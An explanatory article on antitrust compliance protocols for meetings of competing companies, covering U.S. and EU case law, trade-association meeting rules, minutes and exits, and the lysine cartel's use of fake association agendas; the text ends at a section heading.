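# Antitrust compliance protocols for industry safety-sharing meetings

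## Why meetings between competitors carry legal risk

An antitrust compliance protocol is a set of rules for meetings between competitors. Antitrust law, called competition law in most countries outside the United States, prohibits agreements and conduct that suppress competition, and rivals who want to fix a price usually have to talk first. But rivals also have good reasons to talk. Mining companies discuss accidents, engineers write technical standards together, and the frontier labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, share safety and security information through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry body founded in 2023. To keep safety discussions from turning to prices or product plans, trade associations and safety bodies hold these meetings under a protocol in which counsel attends, there is a written agenda, someone takes minutes, some subjects are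 off limits, and rules govern the data that members share.

In the United States, most of the legal risk comes from section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which makes illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. A violation requires both an agreement between separate companies and a restraint of competition. A company that decides on its own to charge more or to delay a product does not violate section 1, even if its competitors independently make the same decision.

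### Which agreements are illegal, and whether safety can excuse them

Courts interpret section 1 as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints, because every contract restrains somebody and a literal reading would abolish contract law. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) that the section "cannot mean what it says". Courts use two methods to identify unreasonable restraints.

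Some agreements are per se illegal, meaning a court condemns them without examining their benefits or effects. Price fixing is the standard example. Once the plaintiff proves such an agreement, the defendants may not argue that the price was fair. Courts normally give the same treatment to a bare output restriction, in which competitors agree to produce, develop or release less than they otherwise would. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which requires the court to study the business, the history of the restraint and the reasons for it, and to weigh the restraint's harms to competition against its benefits to competition.

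Under the rule of reason, only effects on competition count, though the name suggests that any sensible justification might. The Supreme Court settled this in the engineers' case by rejecting a safety justification.

The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers who sold their services to clients. Its code of ethics forbade members to give a client price information that would allow comparison before the client had chosen an engineer. If the client insisted, the engineer had to withdraw. The government sued in 1972. The Society argued that competitive bidding would push engineers to offer the lowest possible fee, that careful design costs more than careless design, and that awarding work to the lowest bidder would therefore endanger the public.

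The trial court struck down the rule without deciding whether any of this was true. The Supreme Court took the case to settle whether the trial court should have examined the facts first, and held that it did not need to. The Society's argument depended on the ban keeping fees up, so the defense confirmed the harm to competition. Congress had already chosen competition as the general policy, and an industry that considers itself a special case must ask Congress for an exemption, as farm cooperatives and insurers had done. The Court also saw no way to limit an exception for dangerous products. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all hurt people if badly made, so such an exception would amount to repealing the Act.

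The Court accepted that cheap work may be worse work and that a client might sensibly care more about quality than price, and it never said the engineers were wrong about safety. An individual engineer could decline to quote a fee until the job was clear, but the engineers could not jointly make that choice for every client in the market.

The ruling still leaves some room for safety cooperation. The Court noted in a footnote that judges had upheld marketing restraints related to product safety if they had no anticompetitive effect and were reasonably ancillary to protecting the public from harm or the seller from liability. It also left the Society free to ask for a narrower ethical rule aimed at deceptively low bids. Justice Blackmun, who agreed with the result, wanted to leave open whether a profession could ever defend a restraint by citing benefits other than competition. He still thought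 this ban far too broad, because it stopped a client from consulting several engineers at once even after giving each complete information about the project.

Companies that tell each other how a component failed, or develop a common test for it, will seldom need a safety defense, because they have not suppressed competition. Companies that agree to hold a product back because they think competition is making everyone careless are in much the same position as the engineers. A court applying this decision would not consider their argument, even if it were correct.

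### How a court finds an agreement that nobody wrote down

People who fix prices rarely sign anything, but a court can infer an agreement from circumstances, without a document or a spoken promise. However, competitors often behave alike without agreeing. In a market with four sellers, for example, each can see the others' prices, guess that a price increase will last, and raise its own price after the first seller does. This is legal, and economists call it tacit collusion while lawyers call it conscious parallelism. A plaintiff who has found parallel conduct therefore also needs plus factors, which are pieces of circumstantial evidence that, combined with that conduct, let a court infer an agreement.

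A long lawsuit over the price of text messages illustrates how meetings between competitors can matter in a conspiracy case. In 2008, customers sued AT&T, Verizon, Sprint, T-Mobile and their trade association, claiming that the carriers had conspired to raise the price of single messages. The carriers asked the court to dismiss the case before the two sides exchanged evidence. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a 2007 Supreme Court decision, a court must grant that request unless the conspiracy described in the complaint is plausible.

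Judge Posner, writing for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, found the price-fixing complaint in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation* (2010) plausible. The customers alleged that four companies sold 90 percent of the country's text messaging, which would make a secret agreement easy to reach and police. Prices had risen while costs fell steeply. The carriers had also replaced a variety of complicated pricing schemes with a uniform one, all at once, and then raised prices by a third. Attendance at association meetings, where the carriers allegedly exchanged price information, was one of several plus factors. They also allegedly sat together on a "leadership council" whose stated mission was to replace competition with "co-opetition". Posner wrote that the price exchange was "not illegal in itself" but makes price fixing easier and harder to detect.

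Three years of discovery followed, in which each side could demand the other's documents and question its witnesses. Posner (2015), in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*, then upheld the lower court's decision to rule for the carriers without a trial. The customers had relied almost entirely on the emails of one T-Mobile executive, who had called a price increase "colusive" (his spelling). The court read this as a complaint about carriers following one another, and there was no evidence that he had ever communicated with anyone at a rival.

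Some of the evidence about meetings counted against the carriers. Their senior people had plenty of chances to talk privately at association retreats, and an AT&T executive had told the association's president that the companies "tend to give the group a heads up" before doing something major. Posner still refused to infer an agreement. Companies outside the alleged conspiracy were often present, and one of the customers' own experts conceded that collusion in front of them was improbable. Price increases came well after the meetings. The four carriers reached 20 cents a message in ten separate steps, and for most of the period T-Mobile charged 5 cents less than Sprint. There was also no evidence of what information was exchanged at the meetings.

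That last gap helped the carriers because the customers had the burden of proof. I would not want an association's lawyer to rely on such a gap if prices had jumped the week after a retreat.

Posner thought the evidence would have been more compelling if the companies had all raised prices immediately after the meeting. A company with no record of the meeting would then have had little evidence to offer in response. But even careful minutes would probably not have ended this suit in 2010, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a complaint takes its factual claims as true. Minutes become useful after discovery, which comes late and is expensive.

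The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow has argued that tacit collusion should be illegal, since customers pay the higher price whether or not sellers explicitly agree on it. Posner answered that a seller has to charge something, and that if matching a rival's price were illegal, courts would have to decide how hard each company must compete. Antitrust law would then resemble the price regulation of public utilities, which the country has largely abolished. Under current law, whether matching prices are legal depends on communication between competitors, which is why lawyers worry so much about meetings.

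### When the exchange of information is itself the problem

Information exchange, in which competitors share business information directly or through a third party, can create legal risk for a company in two ways. A plaintiff can use the exchange as a plus factor, meaning evidence of a hidden agreement on price. A plaintiff can also challenge the exchange itself, even without an agreement on price, because the companies agreed to share the information. A court can then consider under the rule of reason whether that agreement harmed competition.

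The harm comes from sharing competitively sensitive information, which helps a company predict or match a rival's conduct. Examples include future prices, output and product plans. A seller cuts its price to win customers before its rivals react. If every rival learns of the cut within days and matches it, the seller gains little, and sellers soon stop cutting prices.

*American Column & Lumber Company et al. v. United States* (1921) was the U.S. Supreme Court's first decision on information exchange between competitors. Some 365 hardwood producers, who accounted for a third of national output, belonged to an "Open Competition Plan". Each sent a central office daily copies of its orders and invoices, including customers' names, and monthly figures for production and stock. The office then sent these details to all members, broken down by member.

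The Plan's written terms covered only past transactions, but members also answered questionnaires about how much they expected to produce over the next two months and whether they planned to shut down. A statistician, F. R. Gadd, turned the answers into market forecasts, which the members discussed at 49 meetings in a little over a year. At an earlier meeting, in Cincinnati in January 1919, the chairman had warned that "no man is safe in increasing his production."

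The producers had several defenses. Their meetings were open to everyone and poorly attended, and they filed their sales reports with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which conspirators would be unlikely to do. They attributed the rise in prices to heavy rain and pent-up demand after the war, and said that companies across American industry had adopted similar plans on the advice of their lawyers. Brandeis (1921), dissenting in *American Column & Lumber Co. v. United States*, noted that the members were separate and independent businesses in a region with more than 9,000 mills.

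The majority was not persuaded. The Court said that only a definite agreement on production and prices was missing, and it found a substitute in the members' habit of following "their most intelligent competitors", in the constant preaching of harmony, and in reports that immediately exposed any price cut. Although the minutes were in "barest outline", the Court quoted them against the members. The injunction, which appears in the Justice Department's *U. S. v. American Column and Lumber Co*, barred the members from discussing past or future prices at association meetings and from circulating predictions that high prices would last. These restrictions are much like the list of banned subjects in a modern meeting protocol.

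In *Maple Flooring Manufacturers Assn. et al. v. United States* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the makers of hardwood flooring. The 22 companies had sent their association figures on costs, sales, prices and stocks, and the association had circulated average costs and a booklet of freight rates. The government feared that members could all arrive at the same price by adding the freight rate and a customary profit to the average cost. The Court agreed that the members could have used the material that way, but found no evidence that they had.

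The content of the exchange helps explain the different results, but market share does not, since the flooring companies made about 70 percent of national output in 1922, more than twice the hardwood producers' share. The flooring figures covered only closed sales and left out customers' names. They went to the Commerce Department and to trade journals that nearly all the buyers read. The members met monthly but did not discuss prices. Another helpful feature, the removal of the number that identified each mill, came only in July 1923, four months after the government had sued.

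Later courts have paid more attention to market structure. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court said that exchanging price information is not per se illegal and that the main factors to consider are the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. A table of averages that may be harmless among 400 sawmills can be revealing among four companies. This problem is central to the later litigation over Agri Stats, a firm that pools meat producers' data.

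### The stricter European rule

European law requires less proof of agreement. Article 101 of the EU treaty covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In a concerted practice, companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the Dutch mobile operators had met once, in June 2001, and discussed cutting the standard payments they made to dealers for signing up subscribers. The European Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough for a concerted practice. It also presumed that a company that stays active in the market uses what it has learned from its competitors, unless the company proves otherwise.

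A company that says nothing at a meeting with an anticompetitive purpose is also at risk. European courts presume that it took part in the collusion unless it publicly distanced itself, which means making clear to the other participants that it will not go along. American law has no such presumption and treats attendance as one piece of evidence among others. Under both systems, it is sensible for a representative to object to the discussion, leave, and have the minutes record both, but in Europe doing so may be the company's main defense.

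### Who can sue, and what a violation costs

The Justice Department can bring criminal or civil cases under the Sherman Act. The Federal Trade Commission can bring civil cases over the same conduct under its own statute, and state attorneys general can also sue. In 1890, violating the Sherman Act was a misdemeanor with a maximum fine of $5,000. It is now a felony, with fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and $1 million for an individual (Collins, *The Sherman Act*). Individuals also face up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors generally reserve criminal charges for clear cartel conduct such as price fixing and bid rigging, so competitors who start discussing product plans at a safety meeting are more likely to face a civil suit than criminal charges.

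Civil suits can cost more than the fines. A private plaintiff who proves injury to its business or property recovers treble damages (three times its loss) plus attorney's fees. Each conspirator is liable for the whole amount and has no right under federal law to make the others contribute. If four companies overcharge their customers by $100 million, the judgment is $300 million before fees, and a company that refuses to settle can owe all of it except what the others have already paid. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Injured customers in Europe can also sue, but only for their actual loss.

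## The standard meeting rules, as the National Mining Association writes them

The National Mining Association's short *Antitrust Compliance Policy & Meeting Guidelines* gives U.S. mining companies three instructions for running meetings, lists four groups of banned subjects, and refers members to a longer guide for the rest. Other associations have much the same rules, sometimes word for word. The American Chemistry Council's checklist, which dates from January 1989 or earlier, bans discussion of companies' plans for the "design, production, distribution or marketing of particular products." The same ban appears in ASHB's *Anti-Trust Guidelines* (2016), which apply to companies that automate buildings. Unlike the electricity industry's newer protocols, the mining rules have no opening reminder and do not mention wages or boycotts.

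### Notice and agenda

Discussions at a mining association meeting should follow an agenda prepared in advance. Preparing one requires someone to decide what the meeting is for while there is still time to ask a lawyer, and it makes it obvious when a member goes off the agenda to bring up next year's coal contracts. The agenda is also dated evidence of the meeting's purpose, written before anyone expected a lawsuit, so a court may trust it more than an executive's recollection five years later.

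The protection an agenda gives depends on who reads it first, which the mining rules do not specify. At the American Chemistry Council, lawyers approve every agenda before it goes out, and members may add a topic only if the staff representative agrees. The Chlorine Institute's *Antitrust Guidelines for CI Meetings* (2025) reserve legal review for meetings on potentially sensitive issues. In its longer guidelines, the institute tells members not to attend any meeting without an agenda. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (2018) proposes bylaws that require at least fifteen days' notice of a meeting, which gives each company's own lawyer time to ask questions.

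The American Petroleum Institute's *Procedures for Standards Development* (2025) also requires speakers to supply their presentations beforehand and staff to approve any talk on new technology or research. Reviewers can then catch problems that the agenda would not reveal, such as a slide showing one company's repair costs under an item called "pump reliability."

An agenda heading such as "industry outlook" could cover almost anything, and an agenda can be false, as it was in the lysine cartel of the 1990s. The American Concrete Institute's *Antitrust Compliance Toolkit* has local chapters record any deviation from the agenda in the minutes. That helps when a discussion strays unintentionally, but people who set out to fix prices will leave that discussion out of the minutes.

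### Who has to be in the room

The National Mining Association wants one of its staff at every meeting. That person does not have to be a lawyer, and counsel gets involved only if someone is unsure about a topic or a discussion has already gone wrong.

Safety and reliability bodies in other industries differ on this point. Chemical companies write guidelines on preventing fires, explosions and toxic leaks through the Center for Chemical Process Safety, which is part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. The American Petroleum Institute's committees write standards for oil and gas equipment. NERC sets reliability standards for the North American power grid, and its *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) is an agenda package that includes the minutes of two earlier board meetings.

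| Body | Who attends for the body | What its lawyers do | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Mining Association | A staff representative at every meeting | Advise on doubtful topics and after an adjournment | An accurate record of the discussion |
| American Chemistry Council | A staff representative at every meeting | Approve agendas and minutes before distribution | An accurate record of what happened |
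| American Petroleum Institute (standards committees) | Staff receive an invitation to every meeting | Approve any recording or AI transcript | A short statement of the issue, its resolution and next steps |
| Center for Chemical Process Safety | Staff arrange all meetings and join each project subcommittee | No role in the meeting rules | Staff prepare them |
| NERC (board, in practice) | Senior staff, including the general counsel | The general counsel attends and takes antitrust questions | The general counsel submits them as corporate secretary |

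NERC has a lawyer at its board meetings because its general counsel is also its corporate secretary. ReliabilityFirst, one of its regional affiliates, does something similar at committee level. The minutes in its *Risk and Compliance Committee Agenda* (2026) show the chair appointing the general counsel to take the minutes. The other bodies rely on staff and keep lawyers on call. The petroleum institute's rule is the weakest, since staff must be invited but do not have to attend.

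Cost probably explains much of this. Foley & Lardner, a law firm that advises companies on association meetings, recommends having counsel monitor meetings "where warranted" and points out that attending by video is cheaper. But a lawyer can also miss commercially sensitive remarks. When a coal mine moves its longwall machinery to a new section, output drops for weeks, so competitors who hear the date of the move can infer something about next quarter's supply. A mining engineer on the association's staff would probably catch that sooner than most lawyers, though the lawyer would be quicker to see that a joint recommendation about a supplier could amount to a boycott.

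Neither is independent of the members, whose dues help pay both. In *American Column*, the hardwood producers discussed forecasts by F. R. Gadd, their manager of statistics, so a rule requiring staff at every meeting would have changed nothing there.

Under ASHB's guidelines, the presence of staff and counsel "should not invite probing to determine how far a discussion can proceed" before someone cuts it off. A lawyer can interrupt only after hearing something improper, and by then the competitors have heard it too. If an executive gives the date of a plant shutdown, for example, competitors will still know it after the lawyer stops the discussion. Members therefore have to keep improper subjects out themselves, with the lawyer as a backup.

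Outsiders may be a better safeguard than either. In the text-messaging case, Posner thought collusion less likely because companies outside the alleged conspiracy were often present. The petroleum institute opens its standards meetings, except those on policy or budgets, to anyone with a direct and material interest. On a committee that votes on safety-related standards, no single interest category, such as equipment makers or the operators who buy from them, may hold more than a third of the votes. Customers have good reason to object if suppliers discuss prices in front of them. Government officials can also be a safeguard, depending on the terms on which they attend.

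### The opening reminder

Many meetings begin with a short antitrust statement. The *Antitrust Compliance Corporate Policy* (2025) of Texas RE, the grid reliability body for Texas, includes one to read aloud or print in the agenda whenever industry competitors attend. The statement warns participants not to disclose competitively sensitive information, such as vendors' prices or employees' wages. It also reminds them that each company must make its own decisions afterward, which keeps those decisions outside section 1.

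The reminder is mainly useful for engineers who have never had antitrust training. It also gives a junior employee something to point to when a senior executive from another company starts talking about prices.

NERC's minutes for February and April 2026 contain the same sentence, in which the same staff member directs participants to the antitrust guidelines and refers questions to the general counsel. This is good evidence that the reminder is routine, but it doesn't show whether people followed the guidelines. The reminder could also count against participants, because anyone who discussed prices ten minutes later could hardly claim not to have known the rules. People may also start to ignore a statement they hear at every meeting. The concrete institute has an antitrust pop quiz that may help, and its model agenda promises prizes for perfect scores.

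### Subjects that members may not discuss

Mining association members may not agree on, discuss or exchange information about the banned subjects, "in fact or appearance". This ban is broader than antitrust law, which allows many exchanges of information. Texas RE acknowledges that its policy is also stricter than the law in places. An association has good reason to go further than the law requires, because nobody can carry out a rule-of-reason analysis during a meeting.

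The mining list covers costs, forecasts, discounts, warranties and credit terms as well as prices. Without those additions, competitors who had agreed on a price could also discuss how many days customers get to pay. At a safety meeting, prices are most likely to come up through costs. A mine operator can explain how a new ventilation system reduced methane, but if it adds how the system changed its cost per ton, competitors learn something about how low it can set its prices.

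The mining association also bans discussion of future production. The American Chemistry Council's list adds capacity and inventories, and the concrete institute's list also includes limits on research and restrictions on product features. Accident reports can easily include such details alongside safety information. If a report on why a mine flooded also gives the reopening date, competitors learn when the mine's output will return to the market.

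The electricity bodies set different limits because engineers cannot plan a reliable grid without knowing which power plants and lines are coming. Texas RE lets participants discuss plans for new facilities, a subject that the chemical industry's checklist would largely rule out. WECC (2026), the reliability body for the western grid, accepts that a reliability decision may unavoidably harm competition, provided it has a legitimate reliability purpose. The engineers in the 1978 Supreme Court case made a similar argument about safety and lost. WECC has a stronger argument because it works under authority delegated by NERC, whose standards a federal regulator approves. A voluntary safety body should not assume that the same argument would work for it.

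Competitors divide a market when they allocate customers or territories among themselves. Suppose three contractors agree that only the one already familiar with a dangerous site should bid for the next job there. They have divided a market and rigged a bid, even if they believe the arrangement is safer. The mining association also bans barriers to potential competitors and wants the widest possible group of affected parties to have a chance to help set standards.

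Rules about suppliers are probably the hardest for a safety body to follow. The American Chemistry Council bans discussion of matters that might exclude an individual supplier from a market or influence how companies treat it. Read literally, this could stop a member from warning others that a particular manufacturer's valve had cracked under pressure, and such warnings are a large part of why safety meetings exist. Texas RE's version is narrower and covers sensitive information about vendors, such as prices and terms. The Chlorine Institute tells members never to agree to consider excluding a product from the Institute's recommendations if companies can use it safely for its intended purpose. A sensible way to follow all of these rules would be to describe the failure, give the manufacturer a chance to respond, and let each company decide for itself what to buy.

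If the members instead agree to stop buying from the manufacturer, they have organized a boycott. In an example from the concrete institute's quiz, a member proposes that everyone stop doing business with a company that has not completed the association's training programs. The recommended answer is to ask the chair to seek legal advice, even though the proposal might look like responsible enforcement of standards. According to the answer key, canceling orders would look suspicious even if a member had a legitimate reason.

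Wages are on the newer lists because employers compete for workers much as sellers compete for customers. In 2016 the Justice Department announced that it would criminally prosecute employers' agreements to fix pay or not to hire each other's employees. WECC bans discussion of both. ReliabilityFirst's *Antitrust Compliance Policy* (2025) allows discussion of pay only if counsel has approved it as part of the agenda. That exception could be useful in safety work, where it is hard to discuss overtime, fatigue or the loss of experienced operators without mentioning pay.

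A list also has limits that better drafting will not remove. Someone can say that the company is "comfortable with where the market is" and reveal a good deal about prices without stating any. A list written for sellers of coal or chlorine may also omit the information that is most revealing in another industry. Pooling companies' data can make some exchanges safer, but pooled data need their own numerical rules.

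### Stopping a discussion, and leaving it

Any mining company representative or staff member who becomes concerned about a discussion should end it immediately. If the discussion continues, the staff member must adjourn the meeting until counsel is available. The staff member can do this without a vote, even if most attendees want to keep talking.

The concrete institute has a more gradual procedure. A chapter officer first redirects the conversation ("I don't think we can talk about that"), then warns the group that the subject may violate antitrust law. If that fails, the officer can ask the speaker to leave, or end the meeting and say why. TCA, the association of truckload carriers, advises members to postpone doubtful subjects, such as data collection, cooperative research and standard setting, until they can consult counsel. Safety bodies discuss these subjects routinely, so one that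 followed this advice would often have to postpone discussion unless it had a lawyer available.

Adjourning a meeting leaves useful evidence, because the minutes show that the meeting ended early and why. But an association employee has to cut off an executive whose company helps pay the employee's salary, and the executives can continue the discussion in the corridor.

If nobody stops the discussion, a representative can make a recorded departure, which means objecting, leaving and having the minutes say so. Combining several associations' instructions gives the following procedure:

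1. The representative objects out loud and identifies the problem, for example by saying that the group cannot discuss shutdown dates.
2. If the discussion continues, the representative asks the minute-taker to record both the objection and the decision to leave. The National Mining Association puts this request before the exit.
3. The representative leaves in a way that everyone notices. Lawyers call this a "noisy exit", and the correct answer in the concrete institute's quiz involves knocking over a glass of water.
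4. The representative tells a lawyer. CLOC's *Antitrust Guidelines*, from an association of legal operations staff, call for notifying the association's counsel immediately, and the representative's own company will want to know as well.
5. The representative confirms the objection by letter or email and corrects the draft minutes if they leave it out. Foley & Lardner suggest a written follow-up for video meetings in particular, since the host may have muted the person who wants to object.

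Leaving without saying why is much less useful, because even if the minutes show that someone left at 3:10, that person could have been catching a flight.

ACP, a clean-energy association, warns members that merely sitting through an illegal discussion may imply that they went along with it. The warning is prudent, though it makes American law sound stricter than it usually is. A representative who objects to the first improper remark can argue that there was never any agreement, and the minutes and the follow-up email would support that argument. Someone who has already joined a conspiracy has a harder task, because the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. United States* (2013) that the defendant has to prove withdrawal. Under the Court's decision in *Gypsum*, a conspirator can withdraw through acts that are inconsistent with the conspiracy's aim and that the other members are reasonably likely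 to learn about.

Leaving noisily matters more in Europe, where silence counts against a participant. But the *Code of conduct* of EPSC, a European process safety body, only asks a member who witnesses an improper exchange to inform the chairman of the meeting or of the board. Telling the chairman privately may not count as public distancing, since the other companies would not know about it. Even after leaving properly, the representative still knows what the competitors said beforehand, so the company should keep that information away from its pricing and planning staff.

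### Minutes, and why a lawyer's presence does not protect them

In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get legal advice. A lawyer's presence does not by itself turn a discussion of mine ventilation among ten competitors into legal advice. The association's lawyer normally represents the association, not each company in the room. Privilege also does not cover underlying facts, as the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), so a witness may still have to testify about who said what. If the lawyer does give legal advice during the meeting, that part may be privileged, though the presence of other companies can make this hard to establish. ReliabilityFirst's general counsel took the minutes of its April 2026 committee meeting, which appear in a package marked "public".

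Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant, unprivileged documents if the request is proportionate to the case. Either side can also subpoena an association that is not part of the lawsuit. Prosecutors can get minutes through a grand jury, and the Justice Department can demand them in a civil investigation. An association may discard old minutes on a regular schedule, but not once it reasonably expects a lawsuit or an investigation. The American Petroleum Institute keeps its standards minutes for five years or until the next edition of the standard, whichever is longer.

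Minutes can also reach people they weren't written for. House Oversight Committee Democrats have published a record of a May 2017 meeting in Houston between executives from ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell, BP and other oil companies. The record lists the participants and presentations, and notes that a petroleum institute employee gave the antitrust statement.

Associations disagree about how much detail minutes should include. The petroleum institute asks for a short statement of each issue, its resolution and the next steps. The Chlorine Institute asks for minutes that "fully describe" all action taken, but these can still omit most of the discussion. The concrete institute asks for much more, including the matters discussed, the reasons for each action, every vote, and when people joined or left.

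Short minutes give a plaintiff fewer sentences to quote. A secretary's paraphrase of a joke about prices may sound like a confession years later. But brevity did not protect the hardwood producers in *American Column*, and an entry reading "members discussed operations" will not help a company prove its innocence.

It seems better for the minutes of a safety meeting to cover the technical content in detail and who said what only briefly. They should identify the hazard, the evidence, the decision and the reasons, and record any objection in full. The technical detail is the best available proof that the meeting was about safety, and EPSC says that providing this proof is the purpose of its agendas and minutes. Legal review before distribution can correct a careless phrase, but if the lawyer removes an improper discussion that took place, the minutes become false and everyone who attended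 knows it.

Associations are wary of recording meetings. The petroleum institute forbids recordings and AI transcripts or summaries unless its standards director and general counsel's office approve them in writing. The Chlorine Institute bans AI note-taking but allows live captions, and its staff may record a meeting if they announce it. A transcript would help a lawyer show that nobody mentioned prices, but it would also preserve every clumsy remark. An automated summary could attribute to a company something its representative never said.

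### Meals, messages and the days afterward

Conversations at the hotel bar have none of these safeguards, including an agenda and minutes. The mining association warns that "off the record" conversations can count as agreements, and it refuses to approve splinter or "rump" sessions, unofficial meetings held around the official one. The American Chemistry Council applies its list of banned subjects to social gatherings as well, and ASHB adds that members must not discuss them "even in jest". A joke about raising prices looks bad in an email, and the person who heard it may not have been sure it was a joke.

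In one scene from the concrete institute's quiz, several competitors are having a drink after a conference when one says that a price increase will become public on Monday. Even though the news will soon be public, advance notice gives competitors time to plan a matching increase. The recommended response is to refuse the information, end the conversation and call the company's lawyer on the next business day.

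Video meetings create more places for side conversations. Foley & Lardner advises caution with private chats and breakout rooms, and suggests that presenters close other applications before sharing a screen, because a file name or an incoming email can reveal a business plan. Private messages can leave better evidence than a spoken conversation, unless the participants use an app that deletes them. In January 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that they were updating their standard document demands to make clear that companies must preserve such messages.

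Associations also have rules for handling violations. WECC requires participants who realize they have broken its policy to notify a supervisor and its lawyers immediately, and to write down what happened and why. Those who are worried about reporting it can use a hotline instead. The rule helps WECC find problems early, but the written account would be useful to a plaintiff. A conversation with counsel to get legal advice is more likely to be privileged than a report to a supervisor, so it can matter whether a participant talks to counsel first.

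The proposed bylaws of the Center for Chemical Process Safety would let the center's parent institute expel a company it believes has violated antitrust law. An association should use that power carefully because, according to the Chlorine Institute's guidelines, plaintiffs have brought boycott cases over expelled members.

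## The lysine cartel: false agendas and what cartel records show

Lysine is an amino acid that feed companies add to the diets of pigs and chickens. It differs little between producers, so buyers choose almost entirely on price. Until 1991 three companies, Ajinomoto and Kyowa Hakko of Japan and Sewon of South Korea, made all the world's supply and periodically agreed on prices. Then Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), an Illinois crop processor, opened a plant that roughly doubled world capacity. Another Korean company, Cheil Jedang, entered the market at about the same time, and the price eventually fell to about 70 cents a pound.

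The five producers formed a cartel that kept false agendas and used a trade association as cover. The FBI taped most of its meetings, so what the members wrote down can be compared with what they said.

### Fixing the price, then the volumes

In *United States of America v. Michael D. Andreas and Terrance S. Wilson*, Judge Kanne (2000) traced ADM's part in the cartel to a June 1992 meeting in Mexico City. The participants chose Mexico partly to stay outside the reach of American antitrust law. Terrance Wilson, who ran ADM's corn processing division, led the discussion for his company. The participants quickly agreed to raise prices in two stages, and within months the price of lysine rose from $0.70 to $1.05 a pound.

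The producers could not agree on how much each would sell, and the price fell again in 1993 because each gained by undercutting the others. That October, Michael Andreas, ADM's vice chairman, met a senior Ajinomoto executive in Irvine, California, and threatened to flood the market unless they settled the volumes. They reached a deal, and the cartel worked out the details in Tokyo that December. Out of an expected market of 245,000 tons, Ajinomoto would sell 84,000, ADM 67,000, Kyowa 46,000 and Sewon 34,000, leaving 14,000 for Cheil if it joined.

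Each company would phone in its monthly sales to Kanji Mimoto of Ajinomoto. At the end of the year, any company that had sold more than its quota would buy that excess amount from those that had sold less. A price cut might win a company a customer, but the company would have to pay for the extra sales at the end of the year. Mimoto testified that under this arrangement "lowering the price is very silly". Wilson made the same point to the others at a meeting in Hawaii in March 1994, according to a U.S. Department of Justice transcript. He said that if he was sure of his 67,000 tons, ADM would sell at the agreed price and he did not care what the others charged.

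Andreas and Wilson later argued that the jury should have heard economic evidence before condemning the quotas, since no earlier case had involved quite this scheme. The court disagreed and treated the quotas as an output restriction, which is per se illegal, even though they allowed every producer to grow with the market. The court also gave no weight to the possibility that ADM's new plant had created more capacity than the industry could profitably use.

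### Fake meetings and real ones

All five producers met in Paris in October 1992 with an agenda that listed animal rights and the environment. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 7 June 2000* (2001), they discussed only prices. Ajinomoto and its European subsidiary, Eurolysine, had prepared the agenda in the name of Fefana, a Brussels federation that had represented feed additive makers since 1963. The producers also considered setting up an amino acid working group inside Fefana at the meeting.

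Kanne's description of the resulting trade association as fictitious is only partly right. Fefana was a legitimate body, and its amino acid working party held an official meeting at the Brussels office in January 1994. From then on, the producers sometimes invented a Fefana meeting and sometimes attended a real one and fixed prices on the side. ADM had explained in Tokyo that, during an official meeting, one person would book a hotel suite and quietly tell the others where it was.

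| Meeting | Cover | What the producers did |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, October 1992 | Fake Fefana agenda | Kept the European price at 4.00 German marks a kilogram |
| Hawaii, March 1994 | Fake Fefana task force | Gave Cheil a quota of 17,000 tons and set prices country by country |
| Paris, May 1994 | Real working party meeting | Set a European minimum of 5.10 marks |
| Sapporo, August 1994 | Fake Fefana task force | Argued over Sewon's quota and threatened a price war |
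| Amsterdam, December 1994 | Real Fefana meeting | Set a European minimum of 4.80 marks |
| Atlanta, January 1995 | Poultry trade show | Compared 1994 sales with quotas and raised the European price |
| Basel, March 1995 | Real Fefana meeting | Set second-quarter prices for Europe |

Ordinary meeting rules might have stopped the fake meetings. The cartel members wrote the agendas, so requiring association staff to prepare every agenda and attend every meeting would have made it harder to use Fefana's name for a gathering at a resort in Hawaii. The same rule would have done little to stop the price talks in Amsterdam or Basel. A lawyer could have sat through the official session, heard nothing improper and approved accurate minutes while the cartel members discussed prices in a hotel.

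### What the members said about the minutes

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cartel Members Use Trade Association As A Cover For Conspiracy Meetings* includes a transcript of the producers discussing their paperwork in Hawaii. Chaudret said that the minutes of each working party had to go to the association. Mimoto was uneasy because the minutes would include his name. He checked that they could hold the "price talk" the next day, then returned to the subject of names. Wilson called the new association "perfect cover", and Chaudret thought official meetings would give the group an answer if the European authorities asked why it had met.

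The requirement to keep minutes made at least one conspirator nervous. But the group also wanted minutes as evidence that it had met for a proper purpose, much as an honest company does.

In *An Inside Look At A Cartel At Work*, a speech he gave as a senior Justice Department antitrust official, Griffin (2000) described one of the false agendas that the producers submitted to the parent association. It listed legitimate topics, but the only item they reached was "Miscellaneous", which meant prices and quotas. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cartel Members Fix Prices On A Global Basis* has a transcript of the price discussion at the Hawaii meeting. Someone asks for a calculator, and the group arrives at $1.16, which Griffin explained was the price per pound for a truckload in the United States, effective the next day.

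In Atlanta the members staggered their arrivals because their customers were in town for the poultry show. While they waited, they joked that the empty chairs were for Tyson Foods, ConAgra, the FBI and the Federal Trade Commission. Then an FBI agent dressed as a hotel employee knocked on the door. He was returning a briefcase with a hidden recorder, which the FBI's informant had left in the restaurant.

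### How the FBI got in, and the punishments

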